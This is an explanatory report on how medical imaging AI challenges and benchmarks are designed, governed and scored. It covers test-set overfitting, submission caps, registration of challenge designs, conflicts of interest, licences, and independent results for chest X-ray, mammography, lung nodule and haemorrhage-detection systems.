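*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019), the largest study of the question, found less overfitting than theory might suggest. It compared public and private scores in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Participants had often submitted hundreds or thousands of entries, yet the scores mostly agreed, and there was little evidence of substantial overfitting. Where the scores differed markedly, the usual reasons were a small test set or a split that put different kinds of data in the two parts.

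The Kaggle result is good evidence that repeated submissions do little to inflate scores on a large test set. Many of the competitions had thousands of test cases, and with 10,000 cases the best of 1,000 independent submissions would score only 1.3 points above its true performance. Entrants also tend to build on each other's code, so their systems make similar mistakes and their scores differ less by chance. But the median medical imaging challenge in the Reinke survey had 102 test cases, where the same 1,000 submissions could add about 12 points, so the Kaggle result does not justify removing submission caps on a small imaging benchmark.

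### Reporting less information

Organisers can also reveal less about the test set by changing how they report scores. Blum and Hardt's Ladder method updates a participant's score only when a new submission beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the old score stays, so the participant cannot learn anything from tiny changes. Rounding scores has a similar but weaker effect.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a more elaborate method in *The reusable holdout*. Applied to a challenge, it would work like this:

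1. The organisers score each submission on a public set, which participants also hold, and on the hidden set.
2. If the two scores are within a tolerance, which varies slightly at random, the organisers report the public score.
3. If they are further apart, the organisers report the hidden score with a small random error added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, they stop using the hidden set.

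With a tolerance of about three points, a system that scores 85% on the public set and 84% on the hidden set gets 85% back, so its developer learns only that the hidden score is within the tolerance. A system that scores 95% on the public set and 81% on the hidden set has probably been tuned to the public set, and its developer gets a figure near 81%. Participants use up the budget only when they overfit, so developers who avoid overfitting can submit many times. In theory, the number of safe submissions can grow roughly with the square of the number of cases. With exact scores, it grows only in proportion to the number of cases.

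Dwork and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which nothing predicted the answer, so no system could truly beat 50% accuracy. When they reused an ordinary hidden set to choose which variables to include, the apparent accuracy rose above 60%. With their method, it stayed close to 50%.

Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration took up the idea because good medical test sets are scarce, and developers who update their software will be tempted to test each new version on the same scans. Gossmann, Pezeshk and Sahiner (2018), in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, simulated this reuse and found that a system could overfit even when its developer received only one overall score each time. The method of Dwork and colleagues greatly reduced the overfitting but made each score slightly more uncertain. The FDA scientists also extended some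 of its mathematical guarantees to AUC, which is harder to handle than accuracy because it depends on comparing each case with many others.

Methods that protect the hidden answers by adding random error to scores work best on large test sets. Dwork and colleagues' demonstration used 10,000 hidden cases. With 100 cases, chance alone moves a score by about four points, and enough added error to protect the answers would hide most real differences between systems. For most imaging challenges, a strict cap on submissions and a single final submission are simpler and probably safer.

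### How long a test set lasts

How long a test set lasts depends more on how many scores its organisers have reported than on its age. Marot and colleagues note that a standing benchmark usually has only one phase, so it lacks the protection of a final test set that each team uses once. Limiting each team's submissions does not limit the total. If 100 teams each submitted one system to a benchmark with 100 hidden cases, and the systems were independent and equally good, the top score would be about nine points too high. The RSNA's chest X-ray benchmark, with 100 held-back studies, could face this problem if many teams submit to it.

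In its *Call for challenges*, MIDL, an annual conference on deep learning in medical imaging, expects organisers to support a challenge for at least five years. Organisers close it when teams lose interest or a new challenge supersedes it. DoseRAD2026 scheduled a three-month post-challenge phase, to the end of 2026. MAMA-MIA remains open on Codabench with no stated closing date. None of these rules depends on the number of submissions, although organisers could easily publish that number next to the leaderboard.

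Organisers must also decide whether to release the answers. Releasing them lets outsiders find labelling errors and use the cases for research, but it also makes it easier for test cases to end up in training data. MIDL would like organisers to release test data eventually but does not require it, because some of the best data, such as scans from large clinical trials, cannot legally be shared. After the aneurysm contest, the RSNA released the training series and 695 new series from three hospitals that had not taken part, but it appears to have kept the test series private. Researchers can use the new series to test how well a system works on scans from unfamiliar hospitals, but because the answers are public, they are checking their own work without independent verification.

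A private test set becomes less reliable if organisers keep scoring entries after the contest, even if they never release the answers. Kooklan submitted another model to the knee contest after the deadline and received its private score. Late scoring is useful for research, but it lets anyone use the scores to tune a system to the private cases, as entrants could with the public cases during the contest. A private score from this contest in a later paper is therefore weaker evidence than one obtained before the deadline.

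### Replacing cases and comparing versions

Many challenges have a year or edition number in their names, such as DoseRAD2026 and ToothFairy2, but this identifies the event, not the exact data. The RSNA removed two aneurysm training series after the contest because of severe image defects, so entrants trained on 4,348 series and later users will have 4,346. Two series hardly matter in a training set that large, but two cases in a test set of 100 can change a ranking. A score is easier to interpret if the organisers give the cases, answers and scoring program a version number and raise it whenever any of them changes.

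Replacing the cases restores secrecy but makes it hard to compare scores over time. For example, the TriALS organisers scored systems on the same 28 Egyptian patients in 2024 and 2025, and the best Dice score on contrast-enhanced scans rose from 0.742 to 0.791. The 2025 winner scored only 0.721 on 17 Chinese patients. If the organisers had replaced the Egyptian cases with the Chinese ones, the best score would have fallen between 2024 and 2025, and liver software would have seemed to get worse.

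Keeping the same test cases made the comparison fair, but only the winning team entered both years. Elbatel and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to that team's improvements, mainly more training data, and not to progress across the field. The team also had a score from 2024 on the same patients. One final submission a year gives it little to tune on, but a team that entered every year for a decade would learn more from its scores.

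Organisers can replace test cases and still measure progress if they rerun older systems on the new ones. For example, last year's winner might score 80% on the old cases and 74% on the new ones. If this year's winner scores 78% on the new cases, it is four points better, even though its published score is two points lower. Organisers who keep participants' containers can do this with little effort, but they would have to test a commercial model on both sets while it is still available.

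## Who runs a benchmark, and who checks the organisers?

Hidden test sets and submission caps restrain the participants. The organisers need checks too, because they write the scoring rules and hold the answers, and some have colleagues who are competing. Running a benchmark involves at least six decisions, and each can distort the result.

| Decision | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Who sets the task and scoring rules? | The organisers choose a measure on which their own methods do well |
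| Who owns the cases? | A hospital withdraws its data, or a licence stops outsiders from reusing them |
| Who sees the answers? | Someone passes them to a team or trains a system on them |
| Who may enter? | A colleague of the organisers wins with inside knowledge |
| Who may change the rules? | The organisers change the scoring after seeing the results |
| Who pays? | A sponsor has a product in the test |

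The MICCAI conference reviews most of these decisions before a challenge starts. It hosted 66% of the challenges surveyed by Reinke and colleagues, so its review affects much of the field.

### From proposal to paper

MICCAI organisers describe their plans on a form based on BIAS, a guideline for reporting biomedical imaging challenges. *BIAS* (Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues, 2019) follows the model of CONSORT, the checklist that leading medical journals require with reports of randomised trials. The BIAS checklist has 42 main items, such as how the organisers combined scores into a ranking and who labelled the cases. As a form, it lets reviewers examine a design before the challenge takes place.

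RARE2026, the successor to the RARE25 endoscopy challenge, is one of six parts of a larger MICCAI challenge on endoscopic images. MICCAI's call for challenges sets out the steps for 2026:

1. Organisers send a letter of intent by 15 December 2025 and a full proposal by 9 January. At least one of them must belong to the MICCAI Society.
2. Reviewers judge the proposal's likely impact, its relevance, and the quality and novelty of the design. They can ask for revisions or tell organisers with similar plans to merge them. Final decisions come on 13 March.
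3. MICCAI's Special Interest Group for Challenges posts the accepted design on Zenodo, a public archive that keeps successive versions of a file. This is the registered design.
4. Organisers open their websites in early April. If they later want to change the scores, the ranking method or anything else in the design, they must justify and document the change and get MICCAI's approval.
5. They present the results at the conference, and usually write a paper afterwards.

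The endoscopy organisers did make changes. On the first page of their 85-page design, EndoVis' *Endoscopic Vision Challenge 2026*, they call the changes slight and say they have highlighted them in red. *Ischemic Stroke Lesion Segmentation Challenge (ISLES) 2026* (2026), the design for a challenge to outline strokes in brain MRI, had reached its second version on Zenodo by 29 April.

Many changes have harmless causes. MICCAI introduced registration in 2020, and by June the organisers of eight of the 28 challenges had changed their designs, mostly to move dates because of the pandemic. In 2026 the conference moved from Abu Dhabi to Strasbourg and began a week earlier, on 27 September, according to MICCAI's *FAQs* (2026).

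Maier-Hein and colleagues encourage organisers to attach the completed checklist to their paper, with the page on which each item appears, so that a journal's reviewers can see what is missing. But only 57% of the challenges in the Reinke survey had a paper. The median delay between a challenge opening and its paper appearing was 1.6 years and the longest was 6.6, by which time the winning system may be out of date.

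### What registration can and cannot prevent

Registration mainly stops organisers from quietly changing the scoring rules after they have seen the results. In the earlier example of two systems outlining tumours in five patients, System B won on the mean Dice score and System A won on the median. An organiser who saw the scores first could choose either winner and justify the choice. If the organisers had registered the mean in April, they would need MICCAI's approval to switch to the median in September, and anyone could compare the two versions of the design. Registration also commits organisers to a rule for missing results, and that rule changed the winner in the same example.

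Registration works less well when the registered design is vague or wrong. The design for RARE2026 has the final test phase starting in September 2025, a year too early. It names the disease under "assessment aim", where organisers should name the property they want to measure, such as sensitivity. It also allows 20 submissions on the validation set per team member, not per team, which, read literally, gives a team of five 100 attempts. These mistakes probably don't affect the final ranking, for which each team has one submission, but they got through peer review.

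Reviewers also cannot make organisers carry out their plans. VLM3D, a challenge for models that interpret three-dimensional scans, first ran in 2025, and its organisers had mentioned testing systems on scans from Boston. In *VLM3D*, the registration for the second edition, Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they did not use the Boston scans for the official ranking and that no radiologists evaluated the outputs. They have made the Boston test mandatory for 2026 and plan to have radiologists evaluate the best systems. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but they did so in the registration for the next edition, where a reader of the 2025 results might not look.

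Organisers do not always follow the approved plan. Reinke and colleagues found that only 40% of peer-reviewed challenges released their data under the licence that the conference chairs had approved. Registering the plan would also not reveal whether an organiser had privately shared the answers.

Organisers who use Grand Challenge go through another review. The platform's staff assess a proposal's scientific quality, technical feasibility and cost, and reply within four weeks, according to *Make a Challenge Request*. Organisers can upload the MICCAI form instead of describing the design again. Like MICCAI's review, this one takes place before the challenge, so it cannot check how the organisers run it.

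Much of the later scrutiny comes from insiders. MICCAI's Special Interest Group for Challenges and the Grand Challenge team were among the four groups that started the Reinke survey. It is a good sign that they published results that reflect poorly on challenges they had approved or hosted. But nobody independent routinely checks how organisers run their challenges.

### When the organisers' colleagues enter

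Organisers often work at institutes that also develop imaging AI, and their colleagues may want to enter. A colleague could have an advantage even without seeing the test answers. Maier-Hein and colleagues report a case in which people who had annotated the test data also annotated extra training data for only some of the teams. A system trained on those annotations could learn the annotators' habits, such as drawing tumour outlines a little too large, and score higher for matching them. Maier-Hein and colleagues could not say whether the cheating was intentional, and advise organisers to forbid the practice.

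MICCAI's form requires organisers to state a participation policy for members of their own institutes. It gives two examples: barring members from participating, or letting them participate but excluding them from awards and the leaderboard. RARE2026 and CHIMERA-agent, both challenges at the 2026 conference, follow the second policy.

MedVersa, the top-ranked model in ReXrank's 2024–25 challenge, was built by the group that runs ReXrank. A rule against listing organisers' own models would exclude it. This would protect the other entrants but deprive readers of a useful comparison. Organisers could instead list such a model without a rank and state who made it.

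The TriALS liver challenge allowed teams affiliated with the organisers to enter, but barred them from awards and from the public leaderboard. Elbatel and colleagues also describe four safeguards:

1. A separate data-management team produced and held the test labels, and no participating team could see them until after the deadline.
2. Every submission went through the same automated scoring on the Synapse platform, with no manual intervention.
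3. Affiliated teams had the same submission limits as everyone else.
4. The organisers computed the final rankings and analyses after the deadline, so that nobody could adjust a system in response to them.

The first safeguard is the most important, because colleagues who have the test labels could get around the other three. RARE2026 has weaker protection because the organising team in Eindhoven and Amsterdam has the test labels, and colleagues from the same institutions may enter but cannot win a prize.

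Despite the TriALS safeguards, colleagues of the organisers may still know which scanners produced the test images, or that most of the lesions are small, and can train a system accordingly. Outsiders also have to take the organisers' word that the separation was maintained. The organisers invited the top-ranked teams to join the analysis for the paper, so some entrants helped write the account of their own performance. This is common in challenges, since only a system's developers can explain in detail how it works.

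### Who runs RSNA Benchmarks?

RSNA Benchmarks does not go through MICCAI's procedure. RSNA says a working group with representatives from the contributing institutions oversees each benchmark, and a steering committee oversees the whole project. The committee consists of radiologists, AI researchers and informatics experts, but in March 2026 the project's website listed its members as "to be announced". RSNA does not appear to have named them since, and its page for the July 2026 webinar on benchmarking names two speakers and a planner, but no committee.

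Hospitals need to know who the organisers are because they will also decide some of the correct answers. According to RSNA's *CT Abdomen Benchmark*, three radiologists will read each case without seeing one another's answers, and cases where they do not all agree on the main diagnosis will go to a "Benchmark Committee". A hospital cannot judge whether a committee member has an interest in a competing product without knowing who the members are.

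RSNA publishes such lists for other groups, including the chair and members of its *Radiology AI Data Standards Subcommittee (RAIDS)/AI*, which advises on data standards and helps to launch the society's AI contests. Public lists also let readers find out about members' outside roles and weigh them. For example, Felipe Kitamura sits on RSNA's AI Committee and has helped to plan recent contests, and RSNA reports that he is also chief medical officer of Eden, a software company. People with industry experience can be useful organisers, and nothing suggests that Kitamura's job has affected a contest.

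The contributing hospitals may also have an advantage. RSNA offers them influence over the design, early access to the public cases, and authorship or acknowledgement in publications. These are reasonable rewards for supplying data, but they would give a hospital that also develops AI a head start. The hospital would also know its own cases in the private half, and possibly their diagnoses.

If five hospitals each met the minimum quotas and the organisers split every hospital's cases in half, each hospital would supply 20 of the 100 private cases. If one hospital entered a system that had memorised its own 20 cases and got 80% of the others right, the system would score 84%. With 25 hospitals there would be 500 private cases, and the same system would score 80.8%. Recruiting more hospitals reduces this advantage, and organisers could remove it by leaving out a developer's own cases when they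 score its system. RSNA's published plans contain no such rule, but according to them only the organisers hold the private half.

RSNA published the main score and the case quotas before collecting the data, which gives its plan one of the advantages of a registered design. But it published them on an ordinary web page, so if the organisers changed the main score, readers would not automatically have an earlier version to compare it with, as they would on Zenodo.

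### Who pays?

Grand Challenge's base fee of €6,000 includes up to €1,000 of computing and storage. The rest pays for support and for maintaining and developing the platform. Organisers pay this non-refundable fee in advance, according to Grand Challenge's *Challenge Policy & Pricing*. They also agree on a maximum budget for extra computing, and the platform later bills them for what they used, rounded up to the next €250. A challenge that used €400 of extra computing would cost €6,500 in all.

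Each new edition costs €6,000, even if little has changed. A team that repeated its challenge every year for five years would pay €30,000, plus any extra computing and prizes. This makes it harder to keep a benchmark going than to start one, especially on a research grant that ends after a few years. Grand Challenge offers to discuss long-term partnerships with universities and conferences that cannot easily pay.

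Prizes are often smaller than the fee. Reinke and colleagues found monetary prizes in 39% of tasks. Organisers did not disclose the amount for 56% of those tasks. For the rest, the median was €1,814 and the range was €117 to €120,000.

Prizes also influence what entrants work on. The $77,000 in prizes for the RSNA's 2026 knee contest includes the society's first awards for the most efficient models, according to RSNA (2026). Without such awards, entrants have little reason not to combine many large models for a tiny gain in score, even though a hospital may not be able to run the result.

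Sponsors can pay for prizes or computing, as Amazon did for STOIC2021. A sponsor that sells imaging software may have an interest in the task, the scoring or the choice of cases. MICCAI therefore requires organisers to disclose their funding and to state who can see the test labels and when. The RARE2026 organisers report no commercial sponsors but say that the awards will depend on available sponsorship. If they find a sponsor, they should update the design.

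### Data licences and patient privacy

A licence determines who may use the data after a challenge. Under CC BY, a common open licence, anyone may use and share the data, even commercially, if they credit the source. CC BY-NC forbids commercial use, so a company could not use the data to train a product.

According to MICCAI's form, Grand Challenge requires organisers to publish their training data under CC BY. RARE2026, which runs on Grand Challenge, instead lists CC BY-NC. The platform may have made an exception, but a company that relied on the general rule could breach RARE2026's licence by using the data commercially. The RSNA plans to allow commercial use of the public half of its abdominal CT benchmark, which suits a project that invites vendors to take part.

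Some licences forbid "derivatives", or altered versions of the data. Reinke and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a derivative in AI. The term could cover a rotated copy of a scan made for training, or even the trained model.

Privacy law limits what organisers can release under any licence. The RSNA requires hospitals to anonymise cases fully before sending them. For TriALS, ethics committees in Egypt and China approved the use of existing scans, and the Egyptian committee waived the need for each patient's consent. The organisers removed names and other direct identifiers, and removed or shifted dates. The RARE2026 organisers say their images no longer count as personal data under European law. Reinke and colleagues, however, found that 40% of challenge tasks had no description of how organisers had removed patients' identities, and 35% of the tasks that needed ethics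 approval had no information about it.

### Names, code and embargoes

Participants can also act as a check on organisers, because they work with the data for months and are likely to notice faults. Challenge rules can make this easier or harder.

Many challenges forbid anonymous entry. CHIMERA-agent requires participants to show their real name and affiliation on a verified profile before they can appear on a leaderboard, and disqualifies anyone with a duplicate profile. This makes submission caps easier to enforce and conflicts of interest easier to spot, but a student or a company cannot try out a system without risking public embarrassment.

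Challenges have different rules on sharing code. PENGWIN, a 2026 challenge on broken pelvises, requires the top three teams to publish their source code. RARE2026 requires every team to share its code with the organisers, but not with the public. Sharing code with the organisers helps them detect cheating, and publishing it lets outsiders check that a system works as its developers describe.

An embargo stops participants from publishing their results for a time, so that the organisers can publish first. Organisers may have spent years collecting and labelling cases, and the first paper is often their main reward. CHIMERA-agent's embargo lasts 12 months from the conference workshop, and PENGWIN's lasts 12 months from the announcement of the results. RARE2026 participants must wait until the joint paper appears, with no time limit. Some challenge papers take so long that this kind of embargo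 could last for years. A fixed limit is better, with an exception for reports of errors, because an embargo could also delay a participant's paper showing that the test labels were wrong.

### Companies and poor results

Companies enter and sponsor benchmarks, and their employees sometimes help to plan them. A challenge can also lead to a product. MammoScreen, mammography software cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, originated in the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, according to Reinke and colleagues. The RSNA invites vendors to contribute data and expertise to its benchmarks as well as to submit models, so a vendor could help to design a benchmark that it later enters. The society has not published a rule against this.

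Each challenge's rules determine whether a company can hide a poor result. MICCAI's form gives two examples of acceptable policies: organisers may publicly name only the top three methods, or let each team choose whether to publish its results. Under either policy, a hospital that doesn't find a product on the leaderboard cannot tell whether the product did badly or was never entered.

Selective publication also makes the visible results look better than they should. A company that enters five benchmarks and publishes only its best score benefits from luck, just as a team does by submitting many versions of a system. The published score is genuine, but it will lead buyers to expect too much. The company that announced its good result from the 2025 Healthcare AI Challenge might not have announced a bad one.

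Vendors can have good reasons to be wary of entering a benchmark. A product designed for adults in emergency departments may do badly on a benchmark of hospital inpatients, and a buyer who sees only its rank won't know why. On a small test set, a good product can rank low by chance. By the time the organisers publish, the company may have replaced the version they tested. Rules such as PENGWIN's would also require a winning company to give away its source code, which may be its main asset. These risks may keep companies away, and a benchmark without commercial products is of limited use to a hospital choosing between them.

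Organisers could meet most of these concerns without letting companies hide their results. They could publish the list of entrants before scoring and allow withdrawal only until then. They could publish each result with the product's version, its intended use and a short reply from the company. They could also put commercial products in a separate category that does not require companies to release code. A company that wanted to test privately could use a practice set, whose scores would not count as official results.

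The RSNA has not yet published its rules on these points. On its website, it promises open access to "aggregate results", which could mean a score for each product or only an average across all of them. It also invites developers to "contribute results", which suggests that reporting may be voluntary. The society can still require companies to agree to publication before they see their scores.

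## What have independent tests found about imaging AI?

In independent tests, the best systems have outperformed the average radiologist on some narrow questions, such as whether a lung nodule is cancerous. They have done much worse at describing everything wrong on an abnormal X-ray, and products sold for the same purpose have differed widely in quality. All the tests below used stored images from past patients.

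### Chest X-ray reports

The ReXrank Challenge V1.0, which ran from December 2024 to mid-March 2025, tested 24 report-writing models, eight of them new entries. Zhang and colleagues ran the models on 10,000 private studies from 67 American sites and used automatic scores to compare each report with the radiologist's original.

The models did far better on normal X-rays than on abnormal ones. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 had the best result on normal studies, with no significant error in 92% of them. MedVersa did best on abnormal studies, at 43%, compared with 42% for MAIRA-2. When any error that would call for action was counted, MedVersa got only 12% of the abnormal studies right.

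MedVersa's reports had no significant error for 89% of normal X-rays and 43% of abnormal ones, so a hospital's overall result would depend heavily on how many of its X-rays were normal. If four in five were normal, about 80% of MedVersa's reports would be free of significant errors. If only one in five were normal, the figure would be about 52%.

These figures may slightly understate the models' performance. Many of the original reports compare the X-ray with an earlier one that the models did not always receive. Radiologists also disagree with one another, and Zhang and colleagues did not score a second radiologist's reports in the same way, so nobody knows how far 43% falls short of what a radiologist would achieve on this test.

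The model rankings were unstable. The top eight models scored between 0.466 and 0.475 on the private studies, so small changes in the cases or the scoring could reorder them. MedVersa ranked first on the private studies, but 14th on 590 studies from IU X-ray, a public collection, and 13th on 62 studies from another public set. Across 30 of the private sites, it ranked first at several and as low as 20th at one. CXRMate ranked first at three sites and 21st at another. The sites averaged about 150 studies each, so some of this variation is chance, but a hospital still cannot assume that the overall leader would be the best model for its own X-rays.

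Corbière and colleagues recommend using a fixed, all-normal report as a baseline for judging models. This baseline is hard to beat on a mostly normal test set. On ReXrank's 590 IU X-ray studies, the best model, MAIRA-2, averaged 0.369 significant errors per report, compared with 0.381 for the fixed report, a difference that chance could easily explain. MAIRA-2 missed fewer findings per study (0.28 against 0.37) but invented more (0.09 against 0.01). Two newer models, CheXOne and Lingshu-32B, did significantly worse than the fixed report.

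### The current leaderboard

Since the challenge closed, UniRG-CXR, a research prototype introduced in Microsoft's *UniRG*, has taken first place on ReXrank, which it held by 22 January 2026. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, found it still ahead in February, with a score more than 50% above the previous best on the private studies. The leaderboard now ranks models by RadCliQ, whereas the challenge used FineRadScore, so the two rankings are not directly comparable.

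Part of UniRG-CXR's lead on ReXrank probably comes from training for the test. Liu and colleagues rewarded the model during training for scoring well on three of the four metrics that RadCliQ combines. They also trained it on 140,000 public studies from ReXGradient, the collection that supplies ReXrank's private test set. When they tested it on 11,815 private studies from a source it had not trained on, its lead over the best rival shrank to about a fifth. But the training did not only raise the scores it targeted, because UniRG-CXR also improved on RaTEScore, a measure of medical content that was not used in training.

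Liu and colleagues also had four radiologists rate reports on X-rays from a public set. The table compares their ratings with the automatic scores on the 11,815 private studies. MedGemma is Google's open medical model, and GPT-5 is OpenAI's general-purpose model.

| Model | Automatic score (inverse RadCliQ, higher is better) | Radiologists' overall rating (1 to 5) | Errors per report, as counted by radiologists |
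|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 1.11 | 3.92 | 2.49 |
| MedGemma | 0.92 | 3.41 | 3.33 |
| MedVersa | 0.89 | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 3.77 | 2.58 |

The radiologists also ranked UniRG-CXR first, but only narrowly ahead of GPT-5, which had the worst automatic score of the four. The comparison is rough because the radiologists' ranking and the automatic scores were based on different sets of X-rays. But GPT-5 also scored well below MedGemma and MedVersa on the IU X-ray studies. A likely reason is that automatic scores favour models that have learned to phrase reports as the radiologists in these collections do.

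*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) states that many ReXGradient reports are structured, with extra sections and detailed entries, and that RadGraph, one of the scores inside RadCliQ, matches findings poorly in such reports. This criticism comes from a developer whose own model ranked first, with a score of 73%, when a language model judged the reports instead. The developer also concedes that no automatic method yet fully captures report quality.

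### General-purpose models

General-purpose models did badly on private X-rays when scored by automatic measures. In the ReXrank challenge, OpenAI's GPT-4V came 22nd of 24 on the private studies by FineRadScore, although it would have come tenth by GREEN, another automatic measure. On Liu and colleagues' 11,815 private studies, GPT-5 scored lower than its predecessor GPT-4o on all five automatic measures. Ratings by four radiologists suggest that these scores understate GPT-5's performance, but the panel was small and its ratings agreed only moderately.

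Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models could use a patient's earlier X-ray and report, as a radiologist would. They compared the models with a program that copied the earlier report. On a public test set, GPT-5 scored between 0.89 and 0.93, depending on how many times the patient had been X-rayed, and the copying program scored between 0.81 and 0.90. UniRG-CXR scored between 1.34 and 1.39, so the earlier X-rays and reports contained information that a model could use.

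GPT-5 and GPT-4o are no longer OpenAI's latest models, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The held-back half of the RSNA's REVEAL-CXR benchmark could help, but the RSNA does not appear to have published scores on it yet.

### Cancer on mammograms and lung scans

More than 1,500 teams entered the RSNA's 2023 contest on screening mammograms. An analysis led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham tested 1,537 of the submitted algorithms on 10,830 single-breast exams, using pathology results as the reference standard (RSNA, 2025).

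The median algorithm found only 27.6% of the cancers, while correctly clearing 98.7% of the breasts without cancer. Chen explains that the entrants had chosen thresholds that kept false alarms rare. The algorithms found different cancers from one another, so combining them improved detection. The three best together found 60.7% of the cancers, and the ten best found 67.8%. The researchers consider the ten-algorithm combination close in performance to an average screening radiologist in Europe or Australia.

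The comparison with radiologists is weaker than it sounds because RSNA's account mentions no radiologists reading the same exams, so the researchers seem to have relied on typical figures from screening programmes. The combined algorithms still missed about a third of the cancers. All ten missed a 6 mm invasive cancer in a 69-year-old woman and flagged a harmless cluster of calcium in a 58-year-old, and adding more algorithms of the same kind cannot correct errors that they all make.

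The RSNA's test exams came from one American and one Australian site, apparently the same two that supplied the training images. Even so, individual algorithms' performance varied with the site, the make of the mammography machine and the type of cancer. The RSNA's combination of algorithms could do much worse at a new hospital, as the DREAM mammography systems did in Los Angeles.

For lung cancer, a 2026 study by Peeters, Obreja and colleagues tested AI and radiologists on the same cases. *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation* describes LUNA25, a challenge to judge whether a nodule between 5 and 15 mm across is cancerous. Teams trained their systems on 6,163 nodules from an American screening trial. The organisers then tested the systems on 156 malignant and 312 benign nodules from three European trials. They matched the benign nodules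 to the malignant ones by size, so a system could not do well just by treating larger nodules as more suspicious.

The organisers picked the system with the highest AUC and compared it with 65 radiologists on 300 of the nodules. Its AUC was 0.78 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.84), and the radiologists averaged 0.70 (0.65 to 0.74). Peeters and colleagues found that the system correctly classified 12% more of the malignant nodules when set to the radiologists' specificity, and raised 20% fewer false alarms when set to their sensitivity.

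Luck probably inflated the system's lead, because the 300 nodules came from the same set the organisers had used to choose the winner. If ten systems were equally good and made independent mistakes, choosing the winner this way would have added about 0.04 to its AUC, half the lead. The real effect was probably smaller, so some of the lead is likely to be genuine.

The test also differed from a screening clinic. A third of its nodules were malignant, compared with 9% in the training data. The system and the radiologists judged only scans from each person's first screening visit, so they couldn't check whether a nodule had grown, which is one of the main signs doctors look for.

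### Rare findings on chest X-rays

CXR-LT 2026 was a challenge on recognising both common and rare findings. The same lead researchers reported it in two papers, which give the same winning scores. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin et al., February 2026) gives the rankings, including the weaker entries. The teams in seventh to tenth place on the main task did no better than chance, with AUCs of about 0.50. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin et al., April 2026) omits the weaker entries but adds uncertainty intervals and a score for each finding.

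For the main task, teams trained their systems on 142,928 X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection, with labels taken from reports. The systems then had to identify 30 findings on 1,400 other PadChest X-rays whose labels radiologists had reviewed. The organisers ranked teams by mean average precision. For each finding, a program sorts the X-rays from most to least suspicious according to the system. At each X-ray that really has the finding, it calculates the share of X-rays up to that point that have it, then averages those shares. The final score is the mean over all 30 findings, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one.

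The winner scored 0.585 and the runner-up 0.483, but nearly all of the lead came from five findings that involve air in the wrong place: emphysema, pneumothorax, air and fluid together around the lung, air under the skin, and free air in the abdomen. On the other 25 findings, the winner averaged 0.542 and the runner-up 0.539.

The organisers class all five findings as very rare, so the test set probably contained only a few examples of each. For air and fluid around the lung, the winner scored 1.000 and the runner-up 0.013. They would get these scores if only one X-ray showed the finding and the winner ranked it first and the runner-up 77th. That one X-ray would then account for about a third of the winner's overall lead.

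The published intervals (0.540 to 0.621 for the winner, 0.473 to 0.543 for the runner-up) do not fully reflect this fragility. The organisers calculated them by redrawing the test cases at random. If only one X-ray has a finding, each redrawn set either includes that X-ray, and the winner ranks it first again, or omits it, and the finding drops out of the average. The intervals therefore do not account for the possibility that the winner would have ranked another patient's X-ray with the same finding much lower.

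Most teams did worse as findings became rarer. The runner-up's average precision fell from 0.736 on common findings to 0.455 on rare ones and 0.328 on very rare ones. The winner's threshold was too strict to be useful, flagging on average only 30% of the X-rays that had a given finding, compared with 51% for the third-placed team. Small changes to the images reduced every team's performance. When the organisers resized and shifted the X-rays by 10% and added noise to about half of them, the winner's score dropped to 0.529.

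In a second task, systems had to recognise six findings, such as a goitre (an enlarged thyroid gland), for which they had received no training labels. The same team won with a score of 0.432, and the runner-up scored 0.311. At its chosen threshold, the winning system flagged only about a tenth of the X-rays that had each finding.

All three leading teams scored higher on 79 X-rays from the NIH in the United States than on 305 from PadChest, although they had trained on PadChest. Dong and colleagues warn against concluding that the systems transfer well to new data. The organisers had selected the NIH X-rays because they showed one of the six findings, and the clearest examples may have been the most likely to be chosen. The mix of findings also differed, with scoliosis (a curved spine) in 80% of the PadChest X-rays and 35% of the NIH ones.

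The two papers also differ on how radiologists labelled the NIH X-rays. The overview says three radiologists reviewed all 159 candidates, while the longer paper says two did and a third settled their disagreements. The longer paper's counts show that the first two agreed on only 30 of the 79 X-rays in the final set, so the test on images from an unfamiliar hospital consists mostly of X-rays they initially disagreed about.

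### Products on sale

A Dutch study in *Radiology* by Kicky van Leeuwen's team compared seven commercially available products that detect lung nodules on chest X-rays. Oxipit, which makes one of the products, summarises the results. The test set had 386 patients, 144 of whom had at least one nodule. The vendors had no control over the data or the publication, and the researchers keep the images confidential so that they can repeat the test on new products and versions.

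Seventeen human readers had an average AUC of 0.81 for detecting nodules. Four products did significantly better: Lunit (0.93), Annalise.ai (0.90), Oxipit (0.88) and Milvue (0.86). Oxipit's summary gives no scores for the other three products, or for the bone age software that the study also tested. Oxipit's product is mainly meant to report normal X-rays without a radiologist when its confidence is high, and its AUC for nodules does not measure how safely it does that.

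*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between products. It tested three products that detect bleeding inside the skull on consecutive emergency head CT scans from a Stockholm hospital. All three had a CE mark and clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 3,902 scans, 176 showed bleeding.

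| Reader or product | Haemorrhages found (of 176) | False alarms (3,726 scans without one) | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader, usually a trainee | 152 (86%) | 21 | 88% |
| Second reader, a qualified radiologist | 168 (95%) | 17 | 91% |
| Aidoc | 159 (90%) | 39 | 80% |
| Unnamed product B | 112 (64%) | 94 | 54% |
| Unnamed product A | 108 (61%) | 105 | 51% |

Regulatory clearance evidently did not guarantee similar performance. Products A and B each missed more than a third of the haemorrhages, and about half their alarms were false. Hospitals cannot identify these products and avoid them, because their makers asked to remain anonymous.

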